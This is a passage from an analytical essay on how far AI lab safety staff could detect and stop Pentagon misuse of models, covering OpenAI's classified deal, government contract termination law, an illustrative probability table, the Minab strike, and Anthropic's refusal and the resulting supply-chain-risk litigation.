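In defending imperfect filters, Barak assumed that anyone attempting mass surveillance would have to evade them repeatedly. One critic replied that a bigger problem than evasion was that surveillance would look like ordinary data analysis to anyone who didn't know the context. For instance, a request to match two lists of phone locations looks much the same whether the phones belong to a foreign army unit or to people who attended a protest.

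The critic conceded that large-scale patterns of use might reveal the surveillance. But detecting those patterns would be very different from catching someone who asks about pathogens. OpenAI would be trying it for the first time on a classified network, possibly with no stored data, and would have little legal recourse if it failed.

Barak agreed that surveillance would need different methods. He claimed only that the same general process of evaluating the risk and then building safeguards against it would work. Labs already have a similar problem in cybersecurity, he said, where a legitimate coding request can be hard to tell from a malicious one. He conceded that the normal work of the intelligence agencies, which the deal excludes, might be harder to distinguish from abuse.

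The critic then asked Barak to estimate how likely OpenAI would be to stop the Pentagon if it were acting in bad faith and planned to use the company's models for technically legal domestic mass surveillance. The critic thought even 50 per cent would be a big stretch, and added that if Barak thought bad faith unlikely, he should be clear about whether his argument depended on that.

The critic seems to be right about single requests, and Barak's own example of the AI tax auditors supports this. His reply works only for a monitor that compares many requests from many accounts over weeks, so someone has to store those requests. Whether they are stored may therefore matter more to this dispute than the quality of the filters.

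Even a researcher who fully understands a request may not know whether it breaks the contract. OpenAI said its deal excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) reports that legal scholars find it increasingly hard to separate military operations from intelligence work, since both can involve tracking patterns and analysing data about foreigners. The Defense Intelligence Agency does both. Agencies may lawfully buy Americans' data in bulk, so the researcher would have to rely on the surveillance clause OpenAI added in March, which has no published definition of "surveillance".

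Targeting raises a similar problem. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, the model refused. A military version may have to accept such requests, because the published terms don't forbid it from helping a human choose targets. Staff therefore can't copy the consumer rules, and have to judge whether an officer made the decision or only approved the model's suggestion. The text of the requests may not show which.

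### Reporting it without breaking secrecy rules

A cleared researcher can normally discuss classified details only with people who have the right clearance and need the information for their work. If her chief executive isn't one of them, she can tell him that something is wrong but not what it is. OpenAI's account of the deal doesn't name anyone in leadership who could hear all the details. A company that meant to use its right to terminate would want at least one cleared executive with the authority to end the contract.

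Legal protection for such a report is uncertain too, because the main federal whistleblower statute for defence contractors may not cover "other transactions" such as OpenAI's 2025 award. In *Exploring Other Transactions*, the lawyer Tyler Evans (2024) lists "basic whistleblower protections" among the requirements that don't apply to these agreements. An employee who relied on the statute might have to argue in court that it does apply.

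A staff member might go to Congress, but in July Warren still knew only that the contracts allowed "lawful operational use". She had asked Hegseth, among other things, whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as those of 28 February. Without the text, a member of Congress could tell that a use was alarming but not that it broke the agreement. Congress does have one way to get records, through its audit office. The *OT Guide* (2023), the Pentagon's official handbook on other transactions, notes that prototype agreements paying more than $5 million must give the Comptroller General, who runs that office, access to records. Auditors could use that clause to examine contract paperwork, though it may not cover what soldiers typed into a model.

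Soldiers and officials will often know about misuse before any company employee does. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI doubted they would feel able to speak up, and asked The Intercept whether a one-star general could raise the alarm "without the Defense Secretary moving them around".

The department advises its negotiators to consider terms that resolve disputes at the lowest possible level before anyone goes to court. That is probably the best route if one unit is breaking the rules, since a commander may stop the misuse the same day. It is much less useful if the order came from the top. Altman told his staff in March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, so a complaint about one of Hegseth's own decisions would end up with him.

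### Getting leadership to act

OpenAI's leaders took only three days to announce new wording for the contract, but they were under public pressure. A report of misuse from a classified network creates no such pressure. Executives could study it for months, and very few employees would know it existed.

OpenAI's leaders would have good reasons to hesitate before terminating a contract. The government had just tried to cut Anthropic out of defence work for refusing its terms, and a competitor would be ready to take over. Altman said he hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". By that reasoning, a confrontation would be riskier for OpenAI when a rival has the best model.

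However, the company has publicly promised to hold its red lines. If it ignored a breach that later became public, its leaders would have to explain why they had left the models running. A written report from a researcher with a security clearance would make this harder to explain, so it is worth writing even if nobody acts on it at first.

Leaders could also take milder steps than termination, such as complaining privately, tightening a filter or asking the Pentagon to suspend an account. Tillipman points out that termination is a crude remedy because it withdraws the technology from every user, including those who did nothing wrong, and comes after the harmful use.

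Safety researchers would most naturally respond to misuse by tightening a filter, and OpenAI says it has the discretion to do so. Outsiders don't know what happens if the Pentagon then insists that the blocked use is lawful. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would forbid AI systems to refuse a task because of the supplier's own policies. If a Pentagon contract included a similar clause, researchers could still monitor misuse but could no longer block it.

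### Whether the contract lets the company leave

OpenAI's phrase "as with any contract" is misleading because US government contracts are unusual. In ordinary business, a company can generally stop work if its customer seriously breaks the agreement. Most federal contracts let the government terminate for its own convenience but give the contractor no right to terminate (Vinson & Elkins, 2022).

A contractor that believes the government has broken the terms is supposed to file a claim and keep working. The standard disputes clause, as Mondaq quotes it, requires the company to "proceed diligently with performance" until the claim is resolved. Purchases of commercial products carry a similar duty. According to Cohen Seglias' *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance*, a company that refuses the contracting officer's directions during a dispute generally counts as having abandoned or repudiated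 the contract. So a lab that stopped work because the government broke the terms could itself end up in breach. If the lab kept working and won its claim, Tillipman writes, it would usually get money, months or years after the event.

The duty to keep working during a dispute has a small gap. The ordinary clause covers only claims "arising under" the contract, meaning claims that another clause can settle. If the government broke a promise and no clause provided a remedy, the claim would only be one "relating to" the contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Obligation to continue performance* (2026) lets agencies require the company to work through that kind of dispute too, and an alternate version of the clause imposes that requirement. A lab's right to stop could therefore depend on which version its lawyers accepted.

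None of this applies automatically to other transactions, and OpenAI's deal appears to be one. In March Tillipman complained that the company had called it an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal" without identifying its legal form. The records released in September list the classified deal as an amended version of the 2025 award, which DefenseScoop had reported was a prototype other transaction. OpenAI can therefore probably leave only on the terms it negotiated.

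Labs may have obtained a good right to terminate their agreements with the Department of Defense. The department tells its officials that such an agreement should cover when each side may terminate, on what conditions and with how much notice. It mentions poor commercial prospects and a government that is too slow to act as reasons a company might want this right, but doesn't mention misuse of the product.

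It also recommends settling in advance what the company owes if it leaves, which might include repaying the government's investment or handing over software developed during the project. These obligations could make leaving expensive even for a lab with a clear right to do so. Officials should also consider whether they want the power to change terms without the company's consent.

Evans also notes that some of these agreements let either side terminate without giving a reason, but a company that does so may not get paid for work already done. He adds that if an agreement doesn't mention the courts, it can be unclear which court would hear a dispute. He also warns that only officials with actual authority can bind the government. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" the exclusion of agencies such as the NSA. If that promise isn't in the contract, the company would have to show that whoever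 made it had the authority to do so.

The March clauses may help even where they only repeat existing law. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally couldn't go to court to defend the constitutional rights of the people under surveillance, but if the contract contains the same limit, the company can sue for breach of contract. How quickly OpenAI could leave depends on terms it hasn't disclosed, such as the cure period, which is the time a party has to correct a breach before the other may terminate. With a 30-day cure period, the Pentagon could stop the misuse on day 29 and keep the contract. That would be a fairly good result for the researcher who reported the misuse, provided it didn't resume afterward.

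A company can leave more easily by letting its contract expire, because it doesn't have to prove anything to decline a renewal. Google left Project Maven in this way. HigherGov, a database of government awards, records that the possible end date of OpenAI's agreement moved from June 2026 to June 2027. But if staff discovered a misuse just after such an extension, the Pentagon could continue the misuse for most of a year.

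### What a doubtful court case does

One of Barak's critics asked whether OpenAI would really terminate a contract if it had a 50 per cent, or even a 20 per cent, chance of losing in court, since the damages could be enormous.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab would owe $500 million in damages if it ended a contract and a court ruled that it had no right to, and that staying would cost it $150 million in lost customers, lost staff and embarrassment. If the lab has a 50 per cent chance of losing in court, the expected cost of leaving is $250 million, so it stays. If the chance is 20 per cent, the expected cost is $100 million, so it leaves. The break-even point is 30 per cent. Vague wording can therefore keep a lab in a contract that a judge would have let it leave, because its executives have to decide before they know how the judge would rule.

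Barak thought the contract was highly unlikely to end up in court, but that if the government did attempt mass surveillance and a lawsuit followed, the case would probably be a good way to expose it. The threat of exposure gives OpenAI some leverage, perhaps more than the prospect of winning does. That leverage is weaker in classified work, where a court might hear much of the evidence in secret.

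The government might also refuse to let the company end the contract. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude, and that if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement. She concludes that a company doing national security work may not be able to terminate its contract at all.

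### An invented example

Suppose a defence ministry uses a lab's model to build files on peaceful protesters, which the contract forbids. The chances below are made up. Each one assumes the steps above it succeeded.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone at the lab can see the use | 0.3 | 30% |
| That person recognises it as a breach | 0.6 | 18% |
| Secrecy rules let her report it to leadership | 0.7 | 12.6% |
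| Leadership decides to act | 0.4 | 5% |
| The contract lets the lab leave | 0.5 | 2.5% |

The lab ends the contract only about one time in forty, even though none of the steps has a tiny chance of success and two are more likely to succeed than fail.

If better logs raise the chance of detecting misuse from 0.3 to 0.9, the chance of termination triples from 2.5 to about 7.6 per cent. No other single improvement in the table can raise it as much, because no other step starts with such a low probability. Removing every secrecy obstacle would raise it only to 3.6 per cent. But even perfect detection would raise it to just 8.4 per cent, so a lab that has excellent monitoring but neglects its termination clause will still rarely end a contract.

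The calculation leaves out several things, some of which favour the staff. The most important is probably deterrence. An official who knows that cleared researchers read the logs may never start the files on protesters, and nobody will record that as a success. Even a small risk of discovery can be enough to deter an official if it would end their career, but it would do less to deter someone following an order from the minister.

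Staff may also get more than one chance. Suppose the ministry misuses the model once a month for ten months. If the chances of seeing and recognising the misuse start afresh each month, but the other three obstacles are settled once, the lab has about a 12 per cent chance of ending the contract by the end. That chance can never pass 14 per cent, however long the misuse goes on. Treating each month as a fresh 2.5 per cent chance would give a total of about 23 per cent, which is too hopeful because some obstacles, such as a contract with no exit, stay the same from month to month.

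The steps also affect each other. A blatant abuse is easier to see and to recognise, and harder for executives to ignore, so it is more likely to end the contract than the table suggests, while a subtle one is less likely to. The table also counts only termination. In 5 per cent of cases leadership at least decides to act, and it might get the files deleted without ending the contract.

### The Minab school strike

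On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American air strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the Minab strike, he said he did not know.

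According to The Intercept, trade secrecy and national security concerns keep the public, too, from knowing the full extent of American technology companies' involvement in killing abroad.

Amodei's answer is believable, since his company had no way to see the military's prompts. He runs the company and the strike was world news, yet he couldn't tell the public whether his product was involved, which shows how little a lab's leaders may be able to find out.

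Better access might still not have revealed a breach. Anthropic's terms barred lethal autonomous warfare but allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. If an officer approved the strike, Claude could have helped choose the target without anyone breaking the contract. OpenAI's published terms have the same gap. Barak accepted that OpenAI's models might one day help people select targets, which he called "a very heavy burden", and he wanted very extensive testing first.

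A system that alerts leadership to breaches could miss the worst incident involving a model. Researchers with security clearances might have been more useful at Minab as accident investigators. They could have checked the logs to see whether the model had given outdated information about the building or overstated its certainty, and corrected any fault before the next strike. They would have needed access to the logs and the Pentagon's cooperation, but not the right to terminate the contract.

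### What cleared staff are known to have done

Neither OpenAI's account of its deal nor the records The Intercept published describe a case in which cleared staff got a military user suspended or a contract ended. The classified deal was about six months old when the records came out, so there may have been little to report. A successful complaint on a classified network might also never become public, particularly if a commander fixed the problem quietly.

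Microsoft's decision to cut off some services to Israel's Unit 8200 is the closest documented case. But journalists discovered the misuse, and Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service against a foreign customer. A lab that wanted to cut off the Pentagon would be acting against its own government, under terms the Pentagon had helped write.

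## Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

Anthropic had no way to see how the military used Claude, but it could refuse to sign new terms. In February 2026 it became the only large lab to reject "any lawful use". The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and tried to shut it out of defence work. The case is the best available test of what a company's refusal achieves. It is weaker evidence of what staff can achieve, because Anthropic's leaders don't seem to have needed much persuading.

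### The contract and its two red lines

Axios reported that Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were still running only on unclassified ones when the dispute began. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon had granted after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no record that the department had identified a supply-chain risk in the company before 2 March 2026, three days after Hegseth announced one.

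In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which had been in its terms for Pentagon work from the start.

Amodei gave a practical reason for each ban as well as a moral one. He argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that it was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons because a mistake could be very serious. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

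The Pentagon also had a practical objection. A senior official told Axios that the two categories contained a lot of grey area, and that the department couldn't negotiate individual uses with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Emil Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. Still, a commander could reasonably dislike having to phone Anthropic for an urgent exception.

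### The question about the Maduro raid

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the military reportedly used Claude in the operation through Palantir. The official who spoke to Axios said an Anthropic executive then asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used. The official said the question implied disapproval, because people had been shot during the raid. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners except in routine technical conversations.

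The court record doesn't settle whether Anthropic objected to Claude's use in the operation. Michael referred to an unnamed executive's comment to a software vendor but identified no attempt to stop the use. Lin could not tell whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the operation's legality or its morality. Before the government took any action, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic itself submitted press reports to the appeals court that described the company raising concerns with Palantir.

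The raid does not appear to have crossed either red line, and Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms clearly permitted the use. If the executive was only asking how the product had been used, the question was modest. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, so asking its partner was one of its few ways to find out. The government nonetheless cited the question as a reason to distrust the company.

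### The ultimatum

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, threatening otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act and obtain Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential to national defence. Lin later pointed out that a supplier can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

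Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. President Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline.

The two sides kept negotiating after that. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft with the comment "I think we are very close here." The emails in the court record end that day. According to the government, that was also the day The Information published a leaked memo in which Amodei had told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater" and that much of the messaging about its deal was lies. The leak may have helped end the talks, though nobody has shown that it did. The government later used the memo against Anthropic in court.

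### Who decided

Very few people appear in leading roles in the public documents. Amodei wrote the emails to Michael, explained the company's position to the press and issued the refusal. Sarah Heck, the head of policy, attended the decisive February meeting and later gave the court an account of it that the government did not dispute. There is no public record of what policy staff advised.

Safety researchers appear in the record mostly as the source of the evidence. Amodei's case rested on training and test results, which technical staff must have produced. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, explained to the courts how Anthropic builds principles into Claude. No document shows researchers voting on the refusal, petitioning for it or threatening to leave if Anthropic didn't refuse. Some of this may still have happened, since the lawyers had no reason to put it in the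 record.

One explanation for the refusal is that Anthropic's leaders had been safety researchers themselves. Amodei worked on AI safety at Google and led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. The timing supports this explanation, because Amodei had taken his position before employees demanded it in February 2026. The red lines were in the usage policy before the Pentagon objected to them, and in January, a month before the ultimatum, Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against AI abuses by democratic governments. The company also told the court that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

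A research background can't fully explain Anthropic's refusal, however. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were researchers with long-standing worries about AI, and both signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, but Google still agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Unlike Amodei, who ran Anthropic, Hassabis ran one division of a much larger company.

The second explanation is Anthropic's legal structure. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Independent trustees can also choose a majority of its board. This structure protects a chief executive who turns down money for the sake of the mission. But OpenAI's business, which a nonprofit foundation controls, has also been a public-benefit corporation since 2025, and it accepted the Pentagon's terms on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. There is also no public sign that Anthropic's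 trustees took part in the decision.

Anthropic's ownership may also have mattered. In April 2026 Google and Amazon each owned at least 10 per cent of its stock, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Both later signed classified agreements with the Pentagon. They either couldn't prevent Anthropic's refusal or chose not to. An ordinary company whose largest shareholders were eager for defence work might have been less free to refuse.

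The third explanation is that Anthropic feared losing staff. A source told Axios in February that the company faced "internal disquiet" among engineers about working with the Pentagon at all. Anthropic recruits people who care about safety, and rivals would hire them, so Amodei had reason to expect trouble if he gave way. But this is an inference from one anonymous remark. Nobody has reported a petition or a threatened walkout at Anthropic, and the engineers' unease had not stopped the company from becoming the Pentagon's first classified supplier.

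The founders' own convictions are the best supported of the three explanations. The company's structure probably made it easier to act on those convictions, and the mood among staff would have made it risky not to. If this is right, safety researchers shaped the decision mainly by having founded the company, which offers little practical guidance to a researcher employed at Google. Internal messages from February might change this conclusion, particularly if they showed that Amodei was preparing to compromise and staff talked him out of it.

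Anthropic reached level 4 on the scale used here because it declined to sign. It was willing to continue on the existing terms, but the government ended the relationship.

### What the red lines leave out

Critics of Anthropic think its limits were too narrow to deserve the praise they received. The surveillance ban protects only Americans. Claude could analyse intelligence on any number of foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, and Anthropic also permitted offensive cyber operations. Alex Turner copied the Americans-only scope in his petition at Google and later regretted doing so.

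Anthropic could answer that spying abroad is a normal function of any state, and that the Pentagon would never have signed a ban on it. Amodei's essay worried most about governments turning AI on the people who are supposed to hold them to account, which suggests a principle behind the restriction. That principle offers little reassurance to Canadians or Venezuelans, who can't vote in American elections.

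The ban on autonomous weapons may also be temporary. Amodei argued that such uses were outside what "today's technology can safely and reliably do". A better model might remove that objection, and Anthropic's entry in the drone contest suggests that it had no general objection to weapons work. The ban still allows Claude to suggest targets if a person approves each attack, as may have happened in the Iran war. The contract also allowed many uses besides the two that Anthropic fought publicly to exclude.

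### Two designations and two courts

On 27 February, Hegseth went beyond excluding Claude from military systems and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin wrote in March, in the text reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that this would have barred a company from being a defence contractor if, for example, it used Claude for its customer service chatbot. She also noted that the government had never before applied the supply-chain label to an American company.

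The formal designation in March relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| General term for the conduct | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product |
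| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, denied it a fair hearing beforehand and misapplied the statute. She thought officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. One of her reasons was that the government kept working with Anthropic after calling it a threat. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and agencies began discussing how to use it. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started deploying it.

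Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, which Anthropic had never disputed. She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive from the beginning. In April, it declined to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing wartime purchases of AI, as quoted by MeriTalk. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

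In September, two of the three judges upheld the designation under the 2018 law. They agreed that Anthropic's campaigning for AI regulation was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other statute, because Congress had defined the risk more narrowly in that statute.

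In practice, the designation is narrower than Hegseth first announced. Government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That assurance was about the statute Lin later ruled on, so it may not cover the other statute. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor may stop even where the law doesn't require it.

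### How influence over a model became a security risk

The majority's argument matters more to safety staff than the result. Judge Gregory Katsas based it on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product so as to "deny" its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, he took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On his reading, neither word requires bad intentions.

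Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and it wanted to forbid two uses that the Pentagon considered lawful. It could therefore train Claude to refuse something the Pentagon needed. In the majority opinion, Katsas added that trained restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing work for government users more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. He accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but thought the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

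Anthropic's best technical reply was that it couldn't interfere with a model once the Pentagon had installed it, because there was no back door or remote off switch. Katsas answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, since it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

That answer is reasonable up to a point, because a military that plans around a tool needs to know that next year's version will still do the job. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief for the government, makes a similar argument against Lin's ruling in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He says she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

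But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and they can keep the old one if the new one fails. Testing can't cover every possible request, so some risk would remain, as it would with any other lab's model. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and by the end it relied on the claim that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude. The majority replied that Hegseth was entitled to a "clean break".

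Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded from neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage", that Congress meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. Bot Mutiny also quotes her warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

### What the ruling means for safety staff elsewhere

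Every frontier lab uses alignment training to influence its models in the way that worried the majority. Suppose a rival lab accepts all lawful uses, but its researchers then train the next version to refuse to compile files on protesters, which the Pentagon considers lawful. On the majority's reading, the lab has used its control over the product's design to decline a function, and the researchers' good motives are irrelevant. Hegseth would still have to find in writing that excluding the lab was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the majority did not examine the second finding very strictly.

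OpenAI's claim to have "full discretion" over its safety stack looks less secure after this ruling. The Pentagon may be content with the arrangement today, but it can now make a strong legal threat if a filter blocks something it wants to do. Executives who want to avoid trouble could ask researchers to make the models refuse less before anyone complains.

Asking questions has also become riskier. The government used one executive's query about the Maduro raid as evidence against Anthropic, and the majority relied on the resulting uncertainty. If a cleared researcher at another lab wants to know how the military used a model, her own lawyers may now tell her to put nothing in writing. Such advice would weaken the monitoring that OpenAI offered as the main protection in its deal.

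Published research can also be used in the case. Katsas drew on Amodei's account of how the company tries to give Claude a stable character and values through training. Safety researchers publish such accounts so that outsiders can examine their methods, but a government lawyer can quote the accounts to show that the company controls what the model will do.

The majority still left public advocacy protected, at least in principle. Employees can argue for limits on military AI, and a company can campaign for a law, without that speech alone justifying a designation. The ruling puts the risk on companies that insist on limits in their contracts. It also gives a reluctant chief executive a much stronger case for refusing staff who want such limits, because a court has allowed the government to exclude a company that insisted on them.

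### The state of the case in December 2026

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. In its petition of 13 October, Anthropic asked the original panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company also objects to the lack of advance notice. The majority had called any such error harmless because the company later responded without changing Hegseth's mind.

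Legal commentators have given Anthropic some reason for hope. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary, while Congress's statements about the law point to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The rehearing petition was still pending in mid-November, with no known decision since. Even a complete victory would lift the designation but not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or respect the red lines.

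### Who replaced Claude

OpenAI signed a classified deal with the Pentagon on the evening of the ban, and Google followed in April. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements for classified networks with eight companies, including those two. Some of the eight mainly provide chips or cloud computing and so are not direct substitutes for Anthropic, but several have capable models of their own.

Removing Claude took longer. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until September, to do it. When the appeals court ruled later that month, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the Pentagon could continue the removal.

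### Whether refusing only changes the vendor

The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic declined, and other companies agreed. This fits the argument that a refusal changes only which company supplies the AI. Supporters of refusal have several replies, and the events of 2026 are relevant to each.

A lab's refusal can delay the government. Claude was the established model on classified networks, so the Pentagon had to install and test replacements before it could move its most sensitive work to models with fewer contractual limits. The delay probably lasted months, though outsiders don't know when each rival's model became usable. They also don't know whether anyone had planned to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons in that time, so the delay may not have prevented either use.

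Refusal also creates problems for the government. Officials had to replace a system they admired and defend two lawsuits, and they then negotiated over Mythos with the company they had banned. Their interest in Mythos suggests that a lab with an unusually good model keeps some bargaining power even after a public break. But the dispute has badly hurt Anthropic too, and the Pentagon, with eight suppliers on classified networks, is now less dependent on any single lab and can treat the next refusal as an inconvenience.

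A third reply is that a refusal sets a precedent. The strongest evidence is OpenAI's March rewording, in which the Pentagon accepted a clause on purchased data similar to one it had denied Anthropic. If Anthropic had quietly signed in February, OpenAI would have been under less pressure to ask for the clause and the Pentagon would have had less reason to agree, so Anthropic's refusal may have contributed to a level 2 change in a competitor's contract. However, Google's terms in April were weaker, so the improvement did not spread. The legal precedent currently favours the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, although Lin's ruling gives companies an argument against retaliation.

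The most ambitious reply is that refusal could work if the labs stood together. The Pentagon would have had a much harder time if OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits as Anthropic. But in mid-February, before the ultimatum, an official told Axios that one of the three had already agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. The official had an interest in making Anthropic feel isolated, but later events confirmed the claim. Antitrust law also makes it risky for executives to agree terms with competitors. Employees have more freedom to coordinate, but their joint letter did not keep their companies united.

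Support for Anthropic was more united in court, where its backers included four technology trade associations, 149 former judges, retired military officers and, in a personal capacity, employees of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's appeal brief lists no rival lab among the company's supporters, though Microsoft had backed it in California. Most of these groups had good reasons to oppose the designation whatever they thought of the red lines. A defence contractor, for example, may fear arbitrary punishment but still be willing to sell the Pentagon an autonomous weapon.

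### Pressure on Congress

Supporters of refusal also hoped that a public fight would push Congress to act. The fight did draw attention to which uses of AI the Pentagon's contracts allowed. Few people outside the field had reason to ask about this before 2026, but by March of that year the president and the heads of the leading labs were arguing about it in public.

Legislators have produced little so far, and no statute has written either of Anthropic's red lines into law. When Google signed its deal in April, Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking Hegseth for basic facts about the contracts. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act dates from 2025, so it was not a response to the dispute.

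This counts against David Gantt's argument that people demand laws when they can see that nothing protects them, since the lack of protection has been plain since February. But nine months is a short time for Congress, and the Church Committee's work took several years to produce a surveillance law. A documented abuse might move legislators faster than a dispute over contract terms, but abuses are harder to document when the work is classified.

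Congress could also respond to the D.C. Circuit by amending the 2018 law so that a supply-chain risk must come from an adversary, as in the older statute, or involve deception. It would not have to decide anything about weapons or surveillance to do this. Under the amended law, companies could refuse a contract term without risking this particular penalty, and their staff would have a better chance of persuading them to refuse. The Pentagon could still switch to another supplier.
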